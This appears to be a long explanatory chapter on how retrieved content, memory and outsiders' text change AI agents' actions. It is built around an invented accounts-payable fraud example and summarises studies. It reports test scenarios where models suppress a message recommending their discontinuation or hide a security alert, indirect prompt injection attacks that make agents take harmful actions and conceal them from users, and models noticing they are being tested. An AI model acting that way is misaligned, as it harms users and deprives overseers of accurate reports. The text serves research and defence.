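The order of passages used to matter a great deal. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the relevant document was in the middle of the context (the "lost in the middle" effect). Newer models are much less sensitive. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions. On 500 English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, or about ten questions, and 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did slightly better when the document came first or last, but this pattern was even weaker in models that wrote out long reasoning before answering.

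However, the other 19 documents in this test were chosen at random. An agent may find it harder to choose between two emails about the same bank account. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with its reasoning mode on. In 38.4% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information.

Order can also matter more when a model chooses from a list, which is closer to choosing a tool. In multiple-choice tests where the models reasoned briefly before answering, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese depending on which letter marked the correct answer. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 1.5 points in English and 2.2 in Chinese. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one model and language holds for another.

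When more passages are retrieved, each position in the order has less influence. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of how biased documents affect answers, found this in every model it covered. But more passages also make the context longer, and length alone may hurt performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the information for a problem and the question about it. Accuracy fell even when the models could recite the information exactly. With 30,000 blank spaces as padding, Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on a multiple-choice test, while GPT-4o lost one. The size of the effect depended on the model, and both of these models are now old.

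Distracting content seems to be a bigger problem than a modest increase in length. In *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, 600 tokens of neutral padding reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.7%, though this does not rule out an effect at 30,000 tokens. Irrelevant rules that resembled the useful ones reduced accuracy more. With the largest number of these rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 76.6%. GPT-5.4's fell from 68.1% to 54.7% with reasoning off, but only from 98.1% to 96.4% with high reasoning.

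This appears to conflict with Akimitsu's finding that models with reasoning lost about as much accuracy to red herrings as models without it. But Akimitsu compared different models, each in its default mode, while the GPT-5.4 result compares one model with itself. The difference in tasks may also matter. In a logic problem, a model can check step by step whether a rule is needed, whereas Akimitsu's passages could mislead it about what kind of economic problem it was solving. More reasoning probably helps with some distractions, but a firm shouldn't rely on it to stop a plausible email from misleading an agent.

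Irrelevant text can also have large effects on tool-use tasks. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant material to 11 existing tests. In a simulated retail customer-service task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.8 with a clean context, 70.4 with a random document, and 25.2 with a distractor written to resemble the task. On a similar airline task, the tailored distractor lowered its score only from 52 to 44. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and a language model wrote the tailored distractors for the test, so ordinary search results may lower scores less. However, similarity searches do tend to return text that resembles the task.

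### One document leads to another

An agent often writes its own search queries, and it writes them after reading earlier results. With $D_r$ for the documents returned in round $r$ and $q_r$ for the query, the sequence is

$$q_1 \to D_1 \to q_2 \to D_2 \to \cdots$$

A different document in $D_1$ can change $q_2$ and everything after it, even if the store itself doesn't change again.

Suppose the email about the new account mentions that the supplier has restructured. The agent might then search for "supplier restructuring new bank details" instead of the supplier's entry in the register, and find two more emails from the same sender. Because the new query changes the similarity score of every passage in the store, the register entry may fall out of the top three. Whether the sender is honest or a fraudster, the agent then has three emails that agree but all come from one person.

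Consistent with this explanation, Lee and colleagues found that giving models tools such as search and a calculator improved performance when the context was clean, but when it contained distracting material, the models did worse than they had without tools. They attribute this decline partly to mistaken ideas from the distractors recurring in later steps, and partly to agents repeatedly calling search tools and collecting more irrelevant text. The scores don't show how much of the decline came from these feedback loops.

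Accumulated text also affects the decision to stop searching. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on four open-weight models on difficult search questions. As the history grew, the agents increasingly gave up or offered wrong answers that they described as uncertain, long before they ran out of context space. These failures were also more common in histories with more unsuccessful searches. Harder questions lead to longer histories, more unsuccessful searches and more failures, so this correlation alone doesn't establish that the history caused the failures.

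An intervention gives better evidence because it changed what remained in the context while the model and tools stayed the same. On one set of questions, GLM-4.7 gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer in 58.2% of runs. Prompting it to continue only reduced this to 57.8%, but replacing the long history with a summary each time it reached 32,000 tokens reduced it to 1.4%. This was enough to make the agent keep searching. It made 62.8 tool calls on average instead of 27.7, and its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 49.0%. However, it also ran out of turns or space in 41.6% of runs, so some of the original failures were replaced by failures of a different kind.

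Agents working on long tasks usually need some trimming of this kind. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) notes that tool results can take up most of the context. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent that averaged 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem. It also warns that summarising at fixed intervals can erase information the agent still needs. A summary of the accounts-payable agent's history might keep the new account number but drop the phone-check rule. This would have the same effect as the top-three cut, even though the search had returned the rule.

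### Memory across sessions

The email can also influence later tasks if the agent has *memory*, as many do. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes memory as information that persists across tasks, typically in files or databases, and that the software retrieves into later contexts. After paying the invoice, the accounts-payable agent might save the supplier's new account number to avoid searching for it again.

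A month later, a different employee asks the agent to pay the same supplier. The software retrieves the note, so the new account number is in the context before the agent has opened any email. The note may also be shorter and more definite than the email. It might contain only the supplier's name and a number, omitting that the number was a claim by a sender whom someone could check. If the agent didn't save the number's source, it cannot tell whether the number came from the supplier register or an unverified message. Deleting the email doesn't delete the note, and a successful payment may lead the agent to save the number again.

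## How much do decisions change when only the context changes?

Suppose the accounts-payable agent pays the account on file in one run and the new account in another. We can't tell from those two runs whether the bank-account email caused the change. Random sampling could have caused it, or the second search may also have failed to return the phone-check rule. To measure the email's effect, an experimenter runs the agent many times with the email and many times without it, keeping the model, tools, permissions, request and other retrieved content the same, then compares how often the agent takes each action.

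### The paired experiment

If $c_0$ is the context without the email and $c_1$ is the same context with it, the email's effect on an action $a$ is

$$\Delta(a)=p(a\mid c_1)-p(a\mid c_0).$$

In the invented figures from the first invoice table, the email lowers the chance of paying the account on file by 45 percentage points. It raises the chance of paying the new account by 20 points and the chance of asking a person by 25 points.

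When random sampling is on, comparing how often the agent takes each action is safer than comparing individual runs. With those figures, a run with the email and a run without it end in different actions 51% of the time, but two runs with the email differ 62% of the time because the email leaves the agent with three fairly likely actions.

Individual pairs of runs are more informative when random sampling is turned off. If the agent's action changes, the added text almost certainly caused it, though rounding can occasionally flip a near-tie. Comparing pairs can also reveal changes that don't show up in the error rate. If a document corrects ten decisions and spoils ten others, the error rate stays the same even though 20 decisions have changed.

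To study several features at once, an experimenter can set each one at random in every run. Runs with a given feature then have, on average, the same mix of the other features as runs without it, so the experimenter can measure the effect of every feature from one set of runs.

### Odds ratios

Percentage points can mislead when actions start from very different rates. As Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues point out in *Propensity Inference* (2026), a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first is a much larger relative change. They use odds ratios instead. The *odds* of an action are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio compares the odds after a change with the odds before it:

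$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

In the invoice example, the email raises the chance that the agent asks a person from 5% to 30%. The odds go from 5/95 (0.053) to 30/70 (0.429), an odds ratio of 8.1. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and a value below 1 means the action became less likely.

The same odds ratio can mean quite different changes in percentage points. An odds ratio of 1.5 has these effects:

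| Rate before | Rate after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 27.3% | 7.3 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 |

An odds ratio of 1.5 means that a rare action becomes about 1.5 times as common, while an action that already happens half the time becomes only 1.2 times as common.

Odds ratios also fit softmax because it sets the odds between two options from the difference between their scores. At temperature 1, a document that adds 0.41 to that difference multiplies the odds by 1.5, whatever the original odds were. A real tool call involves many such choices, so this is only an approximation. Odds ratios fail when an action never happens in one of the two conditions. For example, if payments to the new account go from 0% to 20%, the formula divides by zero.

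### Twelve features and 23 models

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used this approach to study *unsanctioned behaviour*, their term for actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or people's intentions. They built 11 test environments from six basic scenarios. In one, an assistant sorts Slack messages for a chief executive and could suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, an email filter could classify a genuine security alert as spam.

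They then varied 12 factors by changing the instructions or adding messages and files. They classed six as *strategic* because theories of goal-directed behaviour predict that these would change an AI's incentives. The other six served as a comparison.

| Factor | What changed between runs | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the operator's instructions gave the AI a goal | Strategic |
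| Goal conflict | Whether people's aims in the scenario conflicted with the AI's | Strategic |
| Threat | Whether an AI faced replacement or restriction | Strategic |
| Oversight | Whether a person would apparently review the AI's actions | Strategic |
| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose | Strategic |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether people could supposedly see the AI's written reasoning | Strategic |
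| Warning against misalignment | Whether instructions discouraged actions that people wouldn't want | Non-strategic |
| Independence | Whether instructions favoured acting alone or consulting people | Non-strategic |
| Reasoning instruction | How the AI should think before acting | Non-strategic |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material the environment contained | Non-strategic |
| Date | When the scenario took place | Non-strategic |
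| Reasoning tag | The name of the marker around the AI's written reasoning | Non-strategic |

The researchers tested 23 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 628,653 runs at temperature 1. Software randomly chose a value for each factor in each run, although a few factors did not fit every environment. GPT-5 then judged whether the unsanctioned behaviour had occurred, using a written description for each environment.

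To separate the effects, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a *logistic regression*, which adds up each factor's contribution to the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+c_1(F_1)+\cdots+c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

Here $p$ is the chance of unsanctioned behaviour, $b$ sets the starting rate for a particular model and environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the contribution of factor $i$. Adding logarithms multiplies the odds ratios, so two factors with odds ratios of 1.5 each give a combined odds ratio of 2.25. If the starting rate is 10%, the two factors together raise it to 20%.

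Goal instructions and goal conflicts were the most influential strategic factors in the study by Järviniemi and colleagues. UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, gives an odds ratio of roughly 1.5 for each, depending on how capable the models were. Of the statistically significant effects that either factor had in a particular model and environment, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behaviour.

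Goal conflict is the more informative of the two for an agent that retrieves documents. The operator's instructions included the goal, but the conflict typically came from workplace material that an agent could find in an ordinary search, such as several long Slack messages about a change in the company's strategy.

Explicit instructions also had large effects. Warnings against misaligned actions and instructions about how independently to act were the most influential non-strategic factors. Models generally followed these instructions, so warnings and advice to consult people reduced unsanctioned behaviour. An operator can therefore make an agent much more or less likely to take an unsanctioned action without changing its permissions, but instructions alone don't make the action impossible.

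Overall, strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the regression could explain, and for most models their share was between 30% and 70%. This comparison covers 17 models because the data for the other six were inconclusive. UK AISI cautions that the split is somewhat arbitrary, since testing other factors might have changed it. For example, the reasoning tag had very little effect, and replacing it with a more influential instruction would increase the non-strategic share even if the models themselves stayed the same.

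Rewording a user's instruction had practically no influence on decisions, whereas changing how theatrical a security alert looked had a large one. The effect of irrelevant filler depended on the developer. It increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, had almost no effect on Google's, and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. Whether the unsanctioned action would work mattered little, although the researchers note that they often presented this information less prominently than the goal conflicts and threats.

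The regression is a simplification. Even after the researchers added details specific to each environment, it explained on average only about half of the variation that was not due to chance. They estimated the chance variation by running individual combinations of factors 30 times each for a selection of models and environments.

### What counted as unsanctioned

More capable models appeared to be more sensitive to goal conflict, but this result depends heavily on one scenario. In that scenario, a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of graphics processors, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned behavior. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one.

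Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a reasonable response to a tense situation. In the accounts-payable case, many firms would also prefer the agent to ask a person about the new bank account. When the researchers excluded the four environments where they considered the behaviour most ambiguous, goal instructions and goal conflicts had much smaller effects on the more capable half of the models. The experiment shows that conflict changes what these models do, but it is much weaker evidence that the more capable ones turn against their users.

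Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in 21% of all runs, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't estimates of how often it happens in real use, because the team adjusted the tests to produce it. The first versions of the environments typically produced no cases, so the team rewrote them, in some cases trying around a dozen changes. It also gave more runs to the conditions it expected to encourage the behaviour, with a goal conflict in 75% of runs and a threat of replacement in 50%. Rates varied widely between environments. GPT-5 showed the behaviour in 30% of runs in one environment and never in the other ten.

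Tuning a scenario this way can also create a false effect. Suppose the researchers had included a threat to the AI and kept editing the scenario until the behaviour appeared. Removing the threat would then probably have made the behaviour less frequent even if the threat had no general effect, because they had tuned the other details with the threat present. To reduce this risk, they tested their edits on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models.

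Some models also wrote that the scenario might be a test, so they might act differently in a real office. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that it was, or might be, in an artificial scenario in 30% of the 6,794 runs that the researchers checked for this.

### Changing only a source's label

The goal conflicts took paragraphs of text to describe, so adding them changed many things at once. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller change, altering only the label that described a statement's source and keeping the statement's wording and position the same.

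One study used 450 tasks in which trusted evidence in the context determined the right next action. Each task involved three decisions (which tool to call and what value to give each of two arguments), for a total of 1,350. The researchers then added one statement to the context, marked either as trusted and current or as untrusted and external. The statement either supported the right answer or competed with it. For example, in a task where the right action was to exchange an item, the competing statement called for cancelling the order.

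Five *open-weight* models, whose developers publish their parameters, then chose the actions with random sampling turned off. Changing the label altered 1.7% of decisions when the statement supported the right answer and 5.4% when the statement competed with the right answer.

| Model | Decisions changed, supporting statement | Decisions changed, competing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 0.8% |
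| Qwen3-30B | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.3% | 15.0% |
| All five | 1.7% | 5.4% |

Most of the changes were in a sensible direction. When a competing statement's label went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of decisions changed from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. (With the trusted label, following the competing statement isn't always an obvious mistake, because the rules in the prompt allowed trusted current records to determine the answer.)

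A model can have a low rate of change between labels because it follows the untrusted statement under both, so the error rates are more useful. Without an added statement, the models got 6.7% of decisions wrong. With a competing statement labeled as untrusted, they got 9.5% wrong, even though the prompt stated a rule about which sources could determine an answer. The label and the rule reduced the statement's influence but didn't eliminate it.

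The explicit rule did reduce errors. Without it, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement was 14.9%. Most of the improvement came from Mistral's model, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%. DeepSeek's did not clearly change, going from 27.2% to 28.1%. A firm could reasonably add a written rule about source authority to its agent's instructions, but it would need to test whether its model follows the rule.

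These labels were lines of text in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent keeps track of where information came from as it moves through real search tools, messages or memory. The tasks also deliberately combined reliable and unreliable material, and all five models were open-weight. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often deployed agents make these mistakes.

### Removing the right evidence

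An agent can give the right answer while a reliable source is available and still depend on an unreliable one when that source disappears. In the earlier search example, a new email pushed the phone-check rule out of the agent's context. Liao and colleagues created similar gaps on purpose, using three versions of each context:

1. The *full* version contained all the evidence.
2. The *mixed* version lacked one piece of valid evidence but kept the unauthorised alternatives.
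3. The *clean* version lacked the same piece of evidence and all the unauthorised alternatives.

In one task, the user had authorised two bags, but the context also contained an outdated preference for four. With the full context, Qwen3-4B chose two. After the researchers removed the user's current instruction, it chose four. When they also removed the outdated preference, it chose two again.

Across four models and 12,120 comparisons, this pattern of right, wrong and right again occurred 2.4% of the time (95% interval 2.1% to 3.0%), ranging from 0.5% to 4.1% by model. In these cases, the agent answered correctly in the clean version, which lacked both the valid evidence and the unauthorised alternatives. Its error therefore came from keeping the alternatives, not simply from guessing badly without evidence. When the researchers removed several alternatives together, the test can't show which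 one was responsible.

Contexts with and without unauthorised material led to different actions in 24.6% of comparisons, but many of these changes didn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. With a minimal prompt, Qwen3-4B gave different answers in 24.4% of comparisons, but its error rate was 27.4% with the unauthorised material and 27.3% without it. Someone who looked only at error rates would have concluded that the material had almost no effect.

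The results also depend on the researchers' judgement about which evidence was valid. Three outside annotators relabelled a sample, and their consensus matched the original labels 78.9% of the time. Liao and colleagues didn't repeat the removal test with the new labels, so the test's exact rate is less certain than the statistical interval suggests.

If tests of the accounts-payable agent always include the supplier register, the agent might pay the right account in every test and still rely on an old email when its search doesn't return the register entry.

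### A page's stance, topic and route into the context

The same method can show how retrieved pages affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. Nawal and colleagues found that even pages warning against a request made small models more likely to comply. Their framework, AgentREVEAL, separates the effects of a page's content from those of how the page reaches the model.

They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, whose stance ranged from opposing the requested behaviour to enabling it. Another model scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). These are the averages across eight open-weight models:

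| What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| An off-topic page, through a tool | 1.72 |
| A relevant page opposing the behaviour, through a tool | 2.25 |
| A relevant page enabling the behaviour, through a tool | 2.91 |
| Relevant pages of all stances, through a tool | 2.66 |
| The same relevant pages, pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| The same relevant pages, fetched before the harmful request | 2.44 |

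The share of answers scoring 3 or higher rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% when the model fetched a relevant page through a tool, an odds ratio of about 2.2. An off-topic page had little effect, so using the tool or having more text in the context can't alone explain the increase.

Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page leads a model to draw on what it already knows about a harmful subject, even if the page argues against using that knowledge. One model refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page, but complied after reading an evacuation guide for fire wardens. Harmful details in the answers often did not appear in the pages that argued against harm. When the researchers masked the words specific to the harmful subject, the models refused again, even though the pages still argued against harm.

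The timing of the fetch also mattered. Among the three routes by which the relevant pages reached the model, the average score was lowest when the model first fetched the page on a harmless instruction and received the harmful request in the next message. Seven of the eight models gave less harmful answers this way than when they received the address and the harmful request together. The researchers attribute the difference to commitment, meaning that a model that has already fetched a page for a request may be less likely to refuse that request. Adding a harmless exchange before the combined request achieved only about 35% of the reduction, so the extra turn alone doesn't explain the difference.

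The evidence about timing is stronger than the evidence about stance. The researchers could deliver the same page by different routes, but testing different stances required different pages, which might also have differed in length, authority or vocabulary. The off-topic comparison has the same weakness, although the masking test makes subject matter a more convincing explanation.

The effects were much smaller in several commercial models. Opposing pages raised the mean score by 0.07 to 0.09 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 in two Gemini models. For DeepSeek-V3, fetching the page first made the answers more harmful. Separating the fetch from the request is therefore promising for some agents, but it doesn't safeguard every model.

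### The decision to retrieve

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what entered the context. An agent in use often decides this itself by calling a retrieval tool. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied this earlier choice in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven open-weight models a web address, but not the page's contents, and a tool that could fetch the page. They varied only the request.

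The models called the tool 95% to 100% of the time when asked to summarise the page. When they were asked to use the same page for a harmful purpose, the rate ranged from 7.8% for Mistral-7B to 89.9% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Since the models could clearly use the tool, the difference came from the request.

To find out which part of the request mattered most, the researchers divided 147 harmful requests into a topic, an operation (such as explaining how to produce something) and a detail about how specific the answer should be. They tested all eight combinations of keeping or neutralising each part, replacing the topic or operation with something neutral and removing the detail. On average across the combinations of the other two parts, neutralising the operation changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail.

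The operation also had the largest effect in GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5, ranging from 22.8 to 51.0 points. Among the open-weight models, the effect ranged from −6.1 to 40.1 points, so the average describes some of them poorly. Replacing an operation also changes a request's meaning and sometimes makes the request less natural, so the researchers don't claim that the operation's harmfulness alone caused the 19-point difference.

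Withholding a call doesn't guarantee a safe answer, because the model may already know enough to give a harmful one. The overall chance of a harmful answer is

$$\Pr(\text{harm})=\Pr(\text{call})\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{call})+\Pr(\text{no call})\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{no call}).$$

Mistral-7B called the tool for only 23 of 296 harmful requests, and all 23 calls led to harmful answers. It also gave harmful answers to 64.5% of the requests where it made no call, which brought its overall rate to 67.2%. Across the seven models, the rate of harmful answers after a call averaged 74.5%.

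Mistral-7B's rate was 64.5% without retrieval and 100% with it, but retrieval may not have caused the difference. The model chose when to retrieve, and it may have done so for requests it was already more willing to answer. A firm examining its own records faces the same problem. If the accounts-payable agent searches for extra emails mainly when an invoice looks unusual, payments after those searches might contain more errors even if the emails did no harm. To measure the emails' effect, someone has to add or remove them independently of the agent's choice.

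What an agent writes is also an unreliable guide to what it has done. In 33.6% of the harmful requests where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. This tool could only read a page, so a late refusal still prevented some harm, but it would have come too late if the tool had made a payment. Nawal and colleagues recommend checking tool calls directly, which for the accounts-payable agent would mean checking the payment request as well as the message to the user.

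### From cause to frequency

A paired experiment can show that a change in the context caused a change in an agent's actions under the tested conditions. It identifies the cause more precisely when less of the context changes. If only a source label changes, researchers can attribute the effect to that short piece of text. Introducing a goal conflict or a different web page changes many words at once, so researchers can attribute the effect only to the change as a whole.

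Even a precise result may leave the reason for it uncertain. UK AISI notes that a goal conflict might lead a model to act on its own goals, or might simply make it more likely to notice an opportunity to delete a message. Either explanation could account for the same odds ratio, but they would predict different behavior in untested situations.

How often the behaviour occurs in use also depends on how often each context arises. If $P(c)$ is the share of decisions that an agent makes in context $c$, the overall rate of an action is

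$$\Pr(a)=\sum_c P(c)\,p(a\mid c).$$

The experiments estimate $p(a\mid c)$ for contexts that researchers designed, but they don't measure $P(c)$, how often each context occurs in a firm's actual mailbox. In the invented invoice example, the agent has a 20% chance of paying the new account when the email is in its context, and no chance otherwise. At a firm where such an email appears in one payment decision in 1,000, the agent pays the new account in one decision in 5,000 on average. At a firm where one appears in every 50 decisions, it does so in one in 250. Even a perfect measurement of the email's effect would not show this difference, because the effect is the same at both firms.

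An odds ratio may carry over to ordinary use better than a rate, because a more provocative scenario can increase the behaviour in both conditions without changing the ratio much. But ratios also depend on the scenario: the goal-conflict ratio changed when the researchers left out four environments. A firm that wants to know its own rate needs to record the contexts its agent encounters and test the agent on them.

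Those records can also become out of date quickly, because anyone who can write to the mailbox can affect how often a bank-account email appears. For example, a fraudster who learns that one email in five succeeds has a reason to send more.

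## How can an outsider's text direct the agent?

The email about the new bank account contained a claim, and the agent had to decide what to do about it. The sender could also have addressed the agent directly, telling it to pay the new account and leave the change out of its report to the user. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*, where someone puts instructions into content that an agent will read so that it serves the writer's aim instead of the user's. In a direct injection, the person typing the request writes the hostile text. Greshake and colleagues defined the indirect attack in 2023, according to Rashidi's *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026).

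The sender needs only an address to write to, not access to the firm's systems. If the agent complies, it makes the payment under its own permissions, and the payment passes the permission check because the supplier is approved and the amount is under the limit.

### One sequence of tokens

The software around an agent usually knows where each part of the context came from. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, divide the context at step $t$ into the operator's rules, the user's request, the agent's own history, and whatever the environment has returned, such as emails and web pages. A function $\Gamma$ then turns the four parts into the model's input:

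$$x_t=\Gamma\left(C_{\text{rules}},\,C_{\text{user}},\,C_{\text{agent},t},\,C_{\text{environment},t}\right).$$

The result $x_t$ is a single sequence of tokens, and the model calculates its next action from that sequence alone. Most software adds marker tokens between the parts, for instance to show where a tool result begins. But the markers are also just input, so a token in the email can still raise the score of a tool call, as a token in the user's request can. Training makes models more likely to follow the user and to treat tool results as information. The separation between instructions and data therefore depends on a learned tendency, which some texts overcome.

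Engineers often compare this with SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website has a form for looking up suppliers, and the program behind it inserts the visitor's text directly into a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the query does. The standard remedy is a *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the database a query with a gap in it and, separately, the visitor's text to fill the gap. The database can then use that text only as a value, whatever it contains.

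Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such difference to enforce. Developers who expect a similar fix for prompt injection may build systems that are unsafe without one.

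He prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and perhaps not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

This argument is about current models and doesn't rule out a future one that keeps instructions and data apart. It also applies only to the model, because the software around it can refuse a tool call whatever the model writes. But agents differ from databases in another way, which a better model would not change. A supplier's name in a database never needs to act as a command, whereas an email often contains a request that the user wants the agent to carry out, such as printing a certain reference number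 on a transfer. Ignoring every request in its email would protect an agent from injection, but would also make it much less useful to an accounts department.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers train models to give instructions different weight depending on their source. In this ranking, known as an *instruction hierarchy*, the operator's instructions take priority over the user's, and instructions in retrieved content should not lead the agent to do anything the user didn't ask for.

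OpenAI has automated much of this training with GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks. The Hacker News' *OpenAI's GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) quotes the company's description. GPT-Red trains alongside a group of defender models. It sends a defender an attack, observes the response and tries again. Training rewards GPT-Red when the defender fails, and rewards the defender for resisting the attack and for completing its original task. Without the reward for completing the task, a defender could do well by ignoring everything it read. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red's old attacks work less often, so it has to find new ones.

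The training has greatly improved OpenAI's results. An attack that imitates the model's own reasoning worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). OpenAI also found that Sol had not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra resists indirect injection on 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about 38 to about 2 per 1,000 queries. Astra scored 99.99% on tests of the instruction hierarchy.

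Training of this kind makes the agent less likely to obey injected text, but it doesn't reduce the probability to zero, because softmax gives every option some probability however wide the gap between their scores. If obeying or ignoring the text were a single choice at temperature 1, the improvement from 96.23% to 99.79% would mean the gap between the two scores widened by about 2.9. Always choosing the highest-scoring option instead of sampling would remove the small chance of obeying that particular text, but an attacker could look for another text that gives the wrong action the highest score.

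A developer's test also measures something different from what an attacker wants. With $t_i$ for the attack texts in a test and $a$ for the harmful action, the test estimates the average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(a\mid c+t_i),$$

where $c+t_i$ is the context with the attack text added. An attacker needs only one text for which $p(a\mid c+t)$ is high, and it doesn't have to resemble any of the $N$ in the test. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have got past defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, note with reference to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

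### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues used a competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, to find such texts. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models for prizes totalling $40,000. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and several of the companies whose models were attacked.

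Each scenario started with an agent partway through an ordinary task and gave the attacker control of one piece of content. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker writes part of a marketing email and must use it to get the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An email assistant normally has permission to mark messages as read. Throughout, the organisers chose harmful actions like this one that were close to what the agent was already doing.

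An attack usually counted as a success only if a program confirmed that the agent had made the harmful tool call and a language model judged that the agent's final message hid this from the user. By this standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). Kimi K2's rate was 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Agents calling tools were more vulnerable (4.8%) than agents operating a computer screen (3.1%) or writing code (2.5%).

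These rates count only attacks that the agent also concealed, so they are lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed it in only 23.7% of cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. If an agent reports a payment to the wrong account, the money has still been sent, though the firm might recover it more easily.

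Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because the attackers could read the conversation and knew the exact tool call they had to produce. A fraudster writing to the accounts-payable agent would have to guess both. But the bound depends on the attackers' skill. Help Net Security reports that in a later replica of the Arena, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it tried against GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share of them.

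When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, success depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked on. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a firm uses therefore has a reason to develop the attack against the most resistant one.

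Dziemian (2026) argues in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that even a rate of 0.5% matters for agents that process thousands of outside inputs a day. However, the rate applies only to attacks, and most emails aren't attacks. If one email in 1,000 carried an attack as good as the competitors', an agent that read 5,000 emails a day would receive five attacks a day and fall for one about every 40 days.

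### Results with newer models

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds of the Arena up to August 2026. Gray Swan keeps successful attacks from these rounds as a benchmark, which developers use to test new models. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds in a scenario, averaged over the scenarios.

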